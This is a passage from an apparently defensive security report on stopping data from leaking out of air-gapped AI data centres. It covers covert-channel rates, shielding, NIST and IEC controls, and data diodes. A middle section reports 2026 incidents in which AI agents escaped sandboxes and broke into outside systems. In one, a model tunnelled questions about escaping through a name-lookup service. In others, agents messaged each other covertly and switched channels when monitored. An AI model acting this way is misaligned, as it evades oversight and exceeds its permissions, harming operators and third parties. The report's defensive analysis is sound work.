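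The best published rate for each medium is only the highest so far, and it depends on the test conditions. Guri tested RAMBO on three ordinary desktop computers. A rack of AI servers has far more components that could transmit, but also far more noise to hide the signal, and desktop tests can't show which matters more. RAMBO still worked when its code ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used as a sandbox, although Guri says that heavy work elsewhere on the same physical computer might interrupt it.

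Receivers can be easy to overlook. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) shows that a smartwatch can pick up sound between 18 and 22 kHz, which most adults can't hear, so a site that makes staff leave their phones at the door should make them leave their watches too. Cameras can read indicator lights from tens or even hundreds of metres away, according to Guri's overview, so it is worth checking who can see the footage from the server room's security cameras. If the landlord owns those cameras, they may be on a network with an outside connection.

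Detection is less dependable than keeping receivers away. Guri reports that software that monitors memory for suspicious use raises many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes use memory constantly. Radio monitors also raise false alarms, because harmless equipment gives off emissions too. Malicious code with high privileges may also be able to switch off any software defence on the machine it runs on.

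An assessor with limited time should deal with forgotten cables first. They carry much more data than channels that use sound, light, radio or power lines, and ESET found no confirmed attack through those channels.

### How shielding and noise limit a channel

An assessor can't test every transmitter that someone might invent, but physics limits all of them. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

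C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies the signal can use, in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. Engineers usually give this ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and for every 10 dB below that, the signal is ten times weaker relative to the noise.

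MIRI works through an example in which a transmitter can use 1 GHz of bandwidth, a billion hertz, and the defender wants to hold it to 1,000 bits per second. C divided by B is then one millionth, so:

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069, or about −62 dB

The noise at the receiver has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Shielding and noise both count towards this ratio. Guri measured his memory signal at 38 dB above the noise from half a metre away. A signal that strong across the whole gigahertz would have to fall by 100 dB, and MIRI says that some existing enclosures already achieve that reduction between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

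Shielding reduces the maximum data rate of a leak only slowly while the signal is well above the noise. Cutting the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 10 dB makes the signal ten times weaker but only about halves the maximum rate. Once the signal is far below the noise, the rate falls almost in proportion to the signal, so another 10 dB cuts it to about a tenth. Partial shielding may therefore bring too little benefit to justify the expense.

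Radio signals usually escape from a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block them, through doors, vents and the holes for cables and pipes rather than through the metal. By MIRI's figures, one millimetre of steel absorbs far more than 100 dB at BitJabber's frequency. An AI rack needs a lot of air, power and optical fibre, and MIRI suggests leading these through metal ducts with at least two right-angled bends. Slowly changing magnetic fields do pass through metal. One channel in the table reached 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage, but such low frequencies offer little bandwidth.

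Adding noise works only if the eavesdropper can't predict it, since anyone who knows the noise can subtract it from the recording. MIRI proposes that defenders use subtraction too, by jamming the frequencies around the racks and giving a nearby sensor a copy of the jamming signal, so that it can subtract the jamming and detect anything left over. Guri is more cautious about jammers because they need transmitters inside the secure area, which could themselves become a security risk.

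A filter on a power cable can block high frequencies but must let the mains current through, and even filters built for TEMPEST use commonly leave several kilohertz open. With 10 kHz of bandwidth open and a signal as strong as the noise, the theorem allows 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, it allows about 67,000. MIRI's example unit of eight racks has 64 power cables, which brings the total to between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. These are theoretical limits for purpose-built transmitters, well above the 1,000 bits per second that researchers achieved with software alone. An operator who relies on certified filters alone could still leave open a channel faster than a serial console.

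### Can a site tolerate a few kilobits per second?

MIRI argues that defenders should accept a small leak, much as Lampson suggested in 1973. Blocking every channel completely would be very expensive, but limiting the total leakage to a few thousand bits per second would be fairly cheap. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each would take more than three years to leak. MIRI proposes combining metal enclosures, filters, jammers, sensors and inspections. It estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra.

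The proposal is for checking compliance with a future AI treaty. One side owns the data centre and the other monitors it to make sure nobody is secretly training or running a forbidden model. Training or running such a model usually needs a lot of communication, so a few thousand bits per second are of little use to a cheat. The owner also has a strong reason not to take the risk, because being caught once would expose the violation. MIRI relies on this when it counts inspections and secret sensor capabilities as deterrents.

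A thief who already has the secret data may not care if someone later finds the transmitter, and malicious code can't be deterred at all. MIRI contrasts its treaty case with ordinary secret-keeping, where one mistake by the defender can be enough to lose the secret. But the operator of an isolated site owns the hardware and chooses the suppliers, so it can inspect anything without negotiating access.

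The three-year estimate also assumes that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. With the sevenfold compression used earlier for planning, the 70-billion-parameter model would leak in about six months. With the extrapolated 80-fold compression from Brown and colleagues, it would leak in 16 days. The argument is stronger for larger models, since a trillion parameters would take about 50 years uncompressed and seven years with sevenfold compression, by which time the model would be out of date.

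MIRI's proposed tolerance of 5,000 bits per second doesn't protect short secrets. At that rate, a one-megabyte research document leaks in 27 minutes and a 256-bit key in a twentieth of a second. The tolerance is also 50 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. It is reasonable for stopping secret training runs, but a site that also holds keys and research plans can't use it as a general limit.

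The proposal also has little evidence behind it. It rests on a three-week survey of published work, and MIRI expects anyone adopting the design to first build a prototype and have people attack it. Power cables are a good place to start testing. MIRI expects its combination of jamming and sensing to limit each cable to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, 64 cables would leak 3,200 bits per second, which would use up most of the allowance before counting leaks through radio, sound or cooling water. The test MIRI cites in support achieved 39 dB of noise cancellation in ordinary radios, not on high-voltage cables.

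MIRI also claims that its list of physical channels is complete, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His doubt still seems justified, so a site should leave some margin for unlisted channels.

Hidden transmitters are the hardest part of this assessment. MIRI cites purpose-built ultrasonic devices that sent 180,000 bits per second over six metres of air, compared with about 100 for a computer's loudspeakers. Others sent more than 17 million bits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. Software can't create such a device, so a supplier, repairer or insider would have to install it. Vibration-damping mounts and air gaps between racks would block the route through solid metal, and inspectors could look for the devices.

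Suppose a fraction p of the machines contain a hidden device and inspectors open n machines chosen at random. If they never miss a device in a machine they open, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Opening 60 machines would give a 95 percent chance of discovery if one machine in 20 had a device, but only about 6 percent if one in 1,000 did. A treaty violator would probably need devices in many machines to run a secret training job, while a thief who wants a key may need only one device in the right machine.

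Random inspection is therefore a weak defence for keys. The operator can instead keep the keys on a few machines, inspect every one, and enclose those machines much more tightly than the rest. This should be affordable because a machine that only stores and uses keys needs far less power and cooling than an AI rack. Research documents are harder to confine because people need to read them at workstations with screens, keyboards and sometimes loudspeakers. MIRI's design covers only the racks, so those workstations need their own assessment.

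## When the isolated system is an AI agent

Researchers who study covert channels usually assume that the attacker already has a program running on the isolated computer. When the isolated system is an AI agent, the operator has already given it the ability to run programs, because writing and running them is part of its job.

The agent still needs a receiver outside, and its programs must be able to control whatever sends the signal. A sandboxed program may be able to keep the processor busy but not open a serial port. The assessor should therefore list what the agent's programs can reach separately from what an administrator can reach.

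Malware such as Stuxnet follows a plan that somebody wrote in advance. An agent can explore its surroundings and try another approach if one fails. It may also find flaws that nobody knew about, as agents did in July 2026. The absence of known vulnerabilities in a server's management controller is therefore less reassuring when the server runs an agent than when it runs ordinary software.

### Short questions and incoming answers

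An agent might use a connection to copy its weights out, but their size makes that hard. An agent stuck on a task may only need the answer to a question.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. A research model in a training sandbox had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. Its search tool kept returning irrelevant results, and the sandbox blocked the major search engines. But the model could still reach a name-lookup service, which turns website names into network addresses, and it found a way to question a public chatbot through that service. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen passed on clues to the blogger's identity, and four asked for advice on searching online, loading web pages or escaping the sandbox by a different route.

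Eighteen questions are a tiny amount of data. If each was 200 characters long, a channel at the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second could carry one question in 27 minutes, or about 54 a day. A switch console could carry all 18 in a third of a second. The four questions about getting out are the most worrying, because a short answer might lead an agent to a much faster connection.

Incoming text can also change what an agent is trying to do. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI will train its models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to screen all outside data for hostile content, but admit that nobody can yet detect it reliably. For any link that brings in text, the assessor should find out whether an agent reads that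 text.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the models as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could still use Artifactory, an internal service for storing software packages. In May, agents had already begun sending one another messages through it, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then used a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to escape the sandbox, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models were trying to solve the test and that it did not intend any of this.

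OpenAI missed several early warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had left notes on a message board unknown to employees and hacked four other services. A breakdown was one of the signs of an intrusion, as at the smaller Polish heating plant.

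On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two more cases, both involving outside testers. Irregular, a security testing company, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests online. The fictional target in one test happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into that site through a basic flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and did not have to escape any isolation to reach it.

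Irregular found related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) lists three intrusions into outside systems by Anthropic's Claude and one by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, all during tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the other tests described in OpenAI's August statement. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so isolation did not fail, but the agents took 19 actions outside the networks they had permission to attack. Two of those actions involved an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The same monitoring might not have flagged a few short messages sent over a slow line.

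In all these accounts, the agents got out through ordinary network connections. OpenAI's agents used a package service in July and a name-lookup service in September, and the outside testers' agents had direct internet access. None of them got out through a serial line, a debug port or a management interface. However, the July agents also targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure, so we can't conclude that agents have never tried such an interface.

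### How OpenAI responded

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then resumed jobs as it secured them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

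OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

The September incident happened after these changes. OpenAI then stopped training for 11 days, according to 程. In October it cut off internet access for frontier training altogether (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its models now practise searching on a large stored collection of web pages.

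OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how OpenAI combines the measures. Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that also lets staff stop any research job centrally. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, and also does so if the system itself goes down.

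The speed of the response limits how much data could leave through a slow interface. The table uses the same rates as the earlier calculations, and the hour is the two 30-minute periods combined.

| Way out | Sent in 35 seconds | Sent in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow covert channel (1 bit/s) | 35 bits, or about four characters | 14 keys of 256 bits |
| Serial console | 400 kilobytes | 41 megabytes |
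| Management port | 4.4 gigabytes | 450 gigabytes |

A halt within 35 seconds would stop almost any theft of weights and, on a very slow channel, even the theft of a key. But something has to trigger it, and a detector that looks for internet connections may miss a message on a serial line. The assessor should also check whether halting the model's output stops programs the agent has already started, since one of them might keep sending data on its own.

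A central halt system needs a connection to every job it controls. At an air-gapped site, the assessor's list should include that connection too, and the operator should probably keep the whole system inside the boundary.

OpenAI also wants developers to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the eventual aim as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that making one as rigorous for AI will be difficult. For an isolated site, the argument would have to cover the consoles and controllers as well as the data network.

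### The agent as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insiders, but the first draft of their standard contains no mitigations specific to such models. They argue that defences against hostile states also address much of this threat, and expect later versions to address it more directly. The defences do overlap, since a metal enclosure weakens a radio signal whoever sends it. But defences against human insiders also depend on background checks, interviews and a second person in the room, which are hard to apply to a model.

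Nevo's calculation for fifty employees, which gave a 36 percent chance that none of them leaks, assumes that they choose independently. Fifty copies of one model probably would not. If the copies all behaved alike and the operator was 98 percent confident in the model, the chance that none leaked would still be 98 percent, but in the remaining 2 percent of cases all fifty would try, including any copy the operator was using to watch another.

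Proposals for confining AI are older than any of these systems. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) extended Lampson's confinement problem to an intelligent program that might look for covert channels itself, and suggested restricting both the questions people could ask the program and the form of its answers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) set out principles for software that would let researchers study such programs safely and would withstand information leaks, manipulation of the staff and cyberattacks from inside.

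Nobody could test these ideas against a capable agent at the time. The July incident was a cyberattack from inside, but manipulating people may matter more at a site with a real air gap. An agent can't plug in a cable, but it might persuade a technician to, and a text console gives it a way to write to one.

### Network connections or slow ones?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that ordinary network connections are the pressing problem. Irregular's tests needed only a correct network setting, and shielding would not have helped. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues similarly from experience with Linux security. It warns that containers, a lighter form of isolation than virtual machines, don't reliably contain anything, and that agents are already good at exploiting several flaws in succession. Closing an internal service's route to the internet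 is therefore a higher priority than preventing leaks through indicator lights.

But the agents in these incidents still had network connections, so they had little reason to try anything slower, just as spies have little reason to when they can use USB drives. We therefore learn little from these incidents about what agents would do without those connections.

The best evidence on isolated AI agents comes from tests that OpenAI ran before resuming training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI had its strongest models attack the sandboxes. Some escaped from hardened virtual machines, and some found new routes to the internet. In other tests, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged messages without a network or writable shared files. They did this through hardware and services the machines shared, according to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网*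 (2026), which adds that most of these channels were slow and difficult to use. 程 reports that when OpenAI began monitoring one of them, agents went on to use another.

These results are easy to overstate. The researchers told the agents to communicate, so the tests measured whether they could, not whether they would try to without being told. In most tests, the researchers also chose the channel or supplied the code for the messages, although in one test the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest. The sender and receiver shared hardware, whereas a message that crosses an air gap needs a receiver outside. None of the tests involved an agent sending information out of an air-gapped site through a console or a management controller.

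Priorities depend on the site. Developers who train models in sandboxes on connected networks should deal with the network connections first. A truly air-gapped site has no such connections, so once the assessor has confirmed this, the slow interfaces are among the main remaining ways out.

An agent that escapes its virtual machine may gain whatever access the underlying server has. The interfaces to check first are therefore those the server's own software can reach, especially its link to the management controller. A serial line with no connection to the AI servers can wait. So can a debug port that works only with the cabinet open, because the agent would need a person's help to use it.

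## What security standards require of these interfaces

An assessor who wants a console closed will probably get further by citing a published requirement than by giving an opinion. In the United States, the usual source is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, in 20 families. For example, MA-4 is the fourth control in the maintenance family, and MA-4(3) is an enhancement that makes it stricter. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and private companies can choose to.

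NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do increasing amounts of harm. Five controls bear most directly on slow or forgotten interfaces, but only two of them are in the baselines:

| Control | What the operator must do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| MA-4, remote maintenance | Approve, monitor and record remote maintenance; require a strong login; disconnect afterwards | Low, moderate and high |
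| CM-7, least functionality | Allow only the functions, ports and services the system needs | Low, moderate and high |
| SC-31, covert channel analysis | Look for possible covert channels and estimate their maximum rates | None |
| SC-41, port and device access | Disable or remove the ports and devices on a list | None |
| PE-19, emanations | Prevent leaks through electromagnetic signals | None |

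NIST lets each organisation decide whether it needs the controls that are not in any baseline. An operator can therefore apply the whole high baseline without looking for covert channels or measuring radio emissions. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change any of these five controls.

Many controls contain blanks for the operator to fill in, such as which ports to disable or how often to run a test. Two sites can claim the same control and have very different protection, so the assessor should ask to see what the operator wrote.

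### Remote and local maintenance

MA-4 covers maintenance over any network, including an internal one. An administrator who opens a management controller from another room is therefore doing remote maintenance, even at an air-gapped site. The login must use more than one factor, and replaying a recording of it must not grant access.

Some older controllers and converters accept only a password. The operator can put a protected computer in front of them, as the newest power-grid rules require, and record it as a compensating control. NIST allows these substitutes, which must give comparable protection, where the original control is technically infeasible, but the operator must explain the choice and accept the remaining risk.

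A technician who plugs a laptop into a switch console in the server room is doing local maintenance, so MA-4 does not apply unless the serial line runs through a console server. Adding a console server can therefore change the rules for an existing cable, and the operator may not update the paperwork.

NIST controls MA-3, on tools, and MA-5, on people, cover local maintenance. Their enhancements are stricter than many companies' practice. One requires the operator to confirm that a contractor's laptop holds none of the organisation's information before it leaves the site, or else to wipe, destroy or keep the laptop, unless a named person authorises an exception. Keeping a maintenance laptop permanently on site is probably the easiest way to comply.

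When a repairer lacks the necessary clearance, a technically qualified employee has to supervise the work. Staff must also clear the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its storage before the repairer starts. This would be expensive for a rack in the middle of a training run. NIST permits alternatives only when staff can't clear, remove or disconnect a component, so a busy schedule doesn't qualify. Another enhancement covers people who work near the system but not on it, such as building staff, so an operator could apply it to a cooling contractor.

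Some of MA-4's enhancements address problems described earlier. One requires the operator to verify that a maintenance session has ended, which would catch a console that stays logged in after the engineer unplugs. MA-4(3), which is in the high baseline, requires the computer used for remote maintenance to be about as well protected as the system it services. An administrator's office laptop would not qualify at a site holding frontier model weights. Alternatively, the operator can remove the component, wipe it before the work and inspect it afterwards.

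MA-4 has a weakness for AI sites because NIST describes remote maintenance as something that individuals do. A program that collects temperatures from every management controller, or an AI agent that restarts failed servers, may hold the same passwords as an administrator. An operator could argue that MA-4 covers neither, but it would be safer to require the same approval and logging for both as for a human administrator.

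The catalogue also treats separate management channels as a form of protection. SC-37 covers sending items such as passwords, keys and security updates by an out-of-band route, because a break-in on the main network is not expected to affect that route. This holds only if the second route is itself secure, and Moore's scans of management controllers give reason to doubt that it is.

### Ports, covert channels and emanations

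CM-7 gives the assessor a general argument against any interface that nobody needs. SC-41 is more specific, and NIST says that physically disabling or removing a port is stronger than turning it off in software. SC-41's examples are USB, Thunderbolt, FireWire and disc drives, but not serial or debug ports. An operator can add those, but one that copied only the examples could leave every debug port enabled and still report that it had applied SC-41.

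SC-31 requires an analysis of two kinds of covert channel. In a storage channel, one program leaves information where another can read it. In a timing channel, one program signals another by varying how long something takes. These terms come from the study of leaks inside computers and are a poor fit for signals sent through fan noise or radio waves.

The enhancements to SC-31 are more useful for an AI site than the basic control. They require the operator to test some of the channels, reduce their rates to a chosen limit, and measure those rates where the system runs. NIST warns that rates measured in a laboratory may differ significantly from those in use.

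Unlike the Orange Book, NIST sets no limit of its own, so the operator has to choose one that suits the smallest secret the system holds.

PE-19 covers electromagnetic signals but not sound or vibration. Its enhancement, PE-19(1), requires organisations to follow national emissions policies according to the information's security category or classification. A private company's model weights normally have no government classification, so the company would still have to decide how much shielding they need.

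### Dropping controls because of the air gap

NIST lets organisations tailor a baseline to their circumstances, and lists air-gapped systems and systems with very limited bandwidth among the possible reasons. This is often sensible, since a site with no public services doesn't need rules for protecting them.

But tailoring could also lead to a general exemption like the one the power industry gave serial lines. If an operator drops a control because the site is air-gapped, and the assessor then finds a modem in a console server, that reason no longer holds. The operator should keep a list of the controls it dropped for this reason, so that it can restore them quickly if someone finds a connection.

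### Secure rooms and TEMPEST

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Its technical standards cover walls, locks, alarms, soundproofing and emanations. Thiergart and colleagues adapt them for AI in the draft SL5 standard, which places all hardware with network access to protected information in "Red Zones". The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, with no gaps where pipes and cables pass through. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them.

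Several room rules apply to the interfaces in an AI data centre. Everything in a Red Zone must use cables, and staff must remove or disable any wireless hardware, which would include the modem in a console server. The rules also ban cameras and microphones, which removes some possible receivers for covert signals. An escort with the highest of the draft's five clearances must stay with visiting engineers at all times.

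The draft also adopts ICD 705's alarm rules. Guards must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible outside locked containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away in an unoccupied room. Working servers can't be kept in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to apply. In five minutes, an intruder at a 1-gigabit management port could copy at most 37.5 gigabytes, less than 4 percent of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. Even the serial console could transmit three one-megabyte research documents in that time.

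Following a 1992 TEMPEST document, Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around each Red Zone and dedicated equipment to stop leaks through the power supply. They also require enclosures for racks that process the protected models. These enclosures must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, the same reduction as in MIRI's example. One reason they give is that an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's radio emissions to communicate.

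These rules may be hard for a private company to follow. The 1992 document covers laboratory tests of equipment, so a certificate would not show how a full rack behaves once staff have installed it and cut holes for cooling. The draft links to copies of this document and the rack specification on unofficial websites, and a developer may need government help to obtain current versions. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

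The company's own security chief would certify the rooms, and the draft leaves open whether such self-certification means much. The draft also lets developers apply only part of ICD 705, depending on whether they want to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and the theft of research ideas. An operator that chose the narrower aim might give less protection to research ideas, which are its smallest secrets and the easiest to steal.

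### The industrial standard

IEC 62443, an international family of standards for industrial control systems, deals with some of these interfaces more directly than SP 800-53 does. Under it, operators group equipment into zones and treat the communication channels between zones as "conduits", each with its own security requirements. A serial line can be a conduit even if its messages are not routable. The standard also advises keeping temporarily connected devices, such as a technician's laptop, separate from permanent ones.

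Part 4-2 of IEC 62443, which covers components, requires industrial devices at security level 2 and above to protect their factory diagnostic and test interfaces, including debug ports, against unauthorised use. At level 3 and above, devices must also monitor those interfaces and log attempts to use them. An operator buying cooling controllers or generators can specify the level it wants in the contract.

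IEC 62443 has four security levels, which differ from RAND's five. A supplier who offers "SL3" equipment probably means the IEC level, and such equipment does not make a data centre SL3 in RAND's sense.

### What the AI documents cover

RAND's five security levels set goals more than they list ports to check. They require network isolation only at SL5, so a developer working towards SL3 can keep its weights on a connected network. There, a forgotten console is usually a smaller problem than the network itself.

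Security levels defined by the attackers a site must withstand can also become harder to meet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable. If criminal groups can soon find flaws in controller firmware that once took a state agency's experts to find, a site could fall below SL3 even though its equipment hasn't changed.

The SL5 draft turns the highest security level into specific controls. Version 0.1, from March 2026, still appears to be the latest as of December. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, so it lists only what a developer must add or change. They also kept to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft therefore draws on only ten of the 20 control families, leaving out maintenance, and omits SC-31 and SC-41. It does include CM-7(5), which lets only approved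 software run, and PE-19(1).

An SL5 site would probably still have to control remote maintenance, because Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. They plan to build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 for classified cloud services, which incorporates the strictest federal cloud requirements and the rules for national security systems. That should include MA-4. The other two are less certain to be included because NIST's high baseline omits them, so an operator should add them unless one of the other documents already requires them.

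The detailed mapping to these baselines will come in a later version. The draft cites the 2014 edition of the national security rules, but the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) has since issued *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which works with the current revision of SP 800-53. Operators who start before the mapping appears should use the 2022 edition.

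The draft's central idea is the Weight Enclave, an inner area of the air-gapped network that holds the most valuable models and has a cap on outgoing data. Only tested and signed code may run there, and Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding environments. They do not say whether a management controller's remote console counts as one. It arguably should, because an administrator can use it to start a different operating system. The draft also includes NIST's requirement to test regularly whether information can get out, but does not specify how often. Those tests should cover the consoles and management ports as well as the capped link.

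The draft's firmware requirements also don't fully cover these interfaces. AI chips must reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and must keep their memory inaccessible to the server even if an attacker controls it. Protecting the memory this way would also limit what someone could steal through a compromised management controller. For checking the start-up of other components, the draft relies on the national security rules, which require such checks only where the component supports them. Old converters and controllers, the devices most likely to need these checks, may not support them.

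The draft's zone definitions may also cause problems. "Black Zones" are areas outside the Red Zones with no network path to protected information. An operator that took "network" literally could put a chiller controller in a Black Zone even though a serial line connected it to a computer inside a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues do list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire systems among their open questions.

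NIST's work on AI sites is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, staff, supply chain, power and cooling to a separate effort. It sets no requirements for serial consoles or debug ports. Guo and Tomlinson say that no established standards yet exist specifically for AI data centre security, and they plan to base future guidelines partly on NIST's overlay for supercomputers.

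*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It finds that these standards work well for ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training. Two of the gaps it identifies concern the interfaces in this report. A break-in to the management controllers and related systems could spread across a whole cluster, and data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations except for classified work.

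The foundation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the group of systems whose compromise would expose everything else. It advises operators to isolate the network, restrict access to the controllers, monitor the network where possible and vet firmware suppliers. This is good advice, and more specific about these controllers than the SL5 draft. The foundation also suggests starting from NIST's high baseline and adding the controls AI needs, including SC-31, SC-41 and PE-19, which the baseline omits. The analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a landlord runs the cooling.

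### Where the gaps are

The table compares each interface with the requirements that apply to it. "Filled" means that another document supplies what the AI-specific ones leave out.

| Interface | Requirement | Gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller, logins | MA-4 | Filled by every NIST baseline |
| Management controller, firmware | Start-up checks where the hardware supports them | Real gap for older controllers |
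| Switch console | MA-4 over a network; MA-3 and MA-5 in the room | Filled by NIST's high baseline |
| Serial-to-network converter | MA-4 for people who log in | Real gap for programs and agents that connect automatically |
| Debug port on an AI server | CM-7 in general terms; SC-41 if the operator lists the port | Real gap |
| Debug port on industrial equipment | IEC 62443, part 4-2 | Filled if the purchase contract requires it |
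| Power and cooling controls | IEC 62443; NIST's separate effort to come | Filled if the operator adopts IEC 62443 |
| USB port | SC-41 | Filled only if the operator adds this optional control |
| Radio and power-line leaks | PE-19; TEMPEST measures in the SL5 draft | Filled at SL5; real gap at most other sites |
| Sound and vibration | ICD 705 soundproofing; the SL5 draft's ban on microphones | Partly filled; no limit on the rate |

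An operator can close several of the real gaps in its written requirements without waiting for a new standard, because NIST encourages organisations to add controls for particular threats. The operator can name debug ports in its list for SC-41, apply MA-4 to programs as well as people, and write a maximum rate into SC-31. Old firmware is harder to address. If a controller's hardware can't check a signature, a written requirement won't change that, and the operator has to replace the device or find another way to protect it.

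## Removing, limiting and monitoring the interfaces

Once the assessor has listed every interface, the operator has to decide what to do about each one. The table gives the options from strongest to weakest.

| Choice | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the interface | Nothing can pass through it | The site loses the function | A replacement part brings it back |
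| Disable it in hardware | Software can't turn it back on | Faults become harder to diagnose | Someone with access to the hardware reverses the change |
| Make it one-way | Nothing returns through that link | The sender can't tell whether data arrived | Someone adds a second link in the other direction |
| Cap its rate | No more than the cap multiplied by the time can leave | Large transfers need another route | Small secrets fit under the cap, and other links bypass it |
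| Supervise its use | Nothing by itself, though misuse is easier to catch | Staff time at every use | People skip steps or don't understand what they are watching |

### Removing or disabling an interface

An isolated site has no use for the modem in a console server or the loudspeakers in a workstation, so removing them has almost no drawback. Switch consoles are harder to remove, because engineers need them when a switch has lost its network settings. One compromise is to remove the permanent cables but leave the sockets. An engineer then has to walk to the rack to use the console, and nobody can reach it from another room.

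Designers can go much further. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) planned an AI data centre that could resist a hostile state. They used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses to avoid. They began with a generic design and cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design had custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what could come in. It also had to tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". Their presentation gives no costs or test results, but the conclusion fits the rack described earlier, which comes with 89 management ports for the buyer to deal with.

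Some interfaces are part of a chip or board that the site needs, so the operator can only disable them in hardware, as manufacturers do when they blow the fuses on a debug port. But a replacement board may arrive with its wireless module working and its debug port open, and a technician hurrying to get a rack running again may not check. Staff should therefore modify and test every spare before storing it.

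### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction, with a transmitter and a receiver at each end. According to DZone's *Using data diodes for one way information transfer*, most data diodes have only one fibre and leave out a transmitter or a receiver. The receiving side then has nothing to send with, so even an attacker who controls all its software can't make it reply. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) describes this as removing the physical data path.

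Diodes for RS-232 serial lines also exist, but they are rare. DZone warns that the standard includes control lines, which might let data return to the source. An assessor who finds a one-way serial link should therefore check every wire in the cable, not just the data line.

The direction of a diode determines what it protects against. If it points into the site, software and training data can come in and nothing can leave through it, but a malicious file can still enter. If it points outwards, the site can send temperature readings and logs to a monitoring centre, and nobody outside can send a command back over the link.

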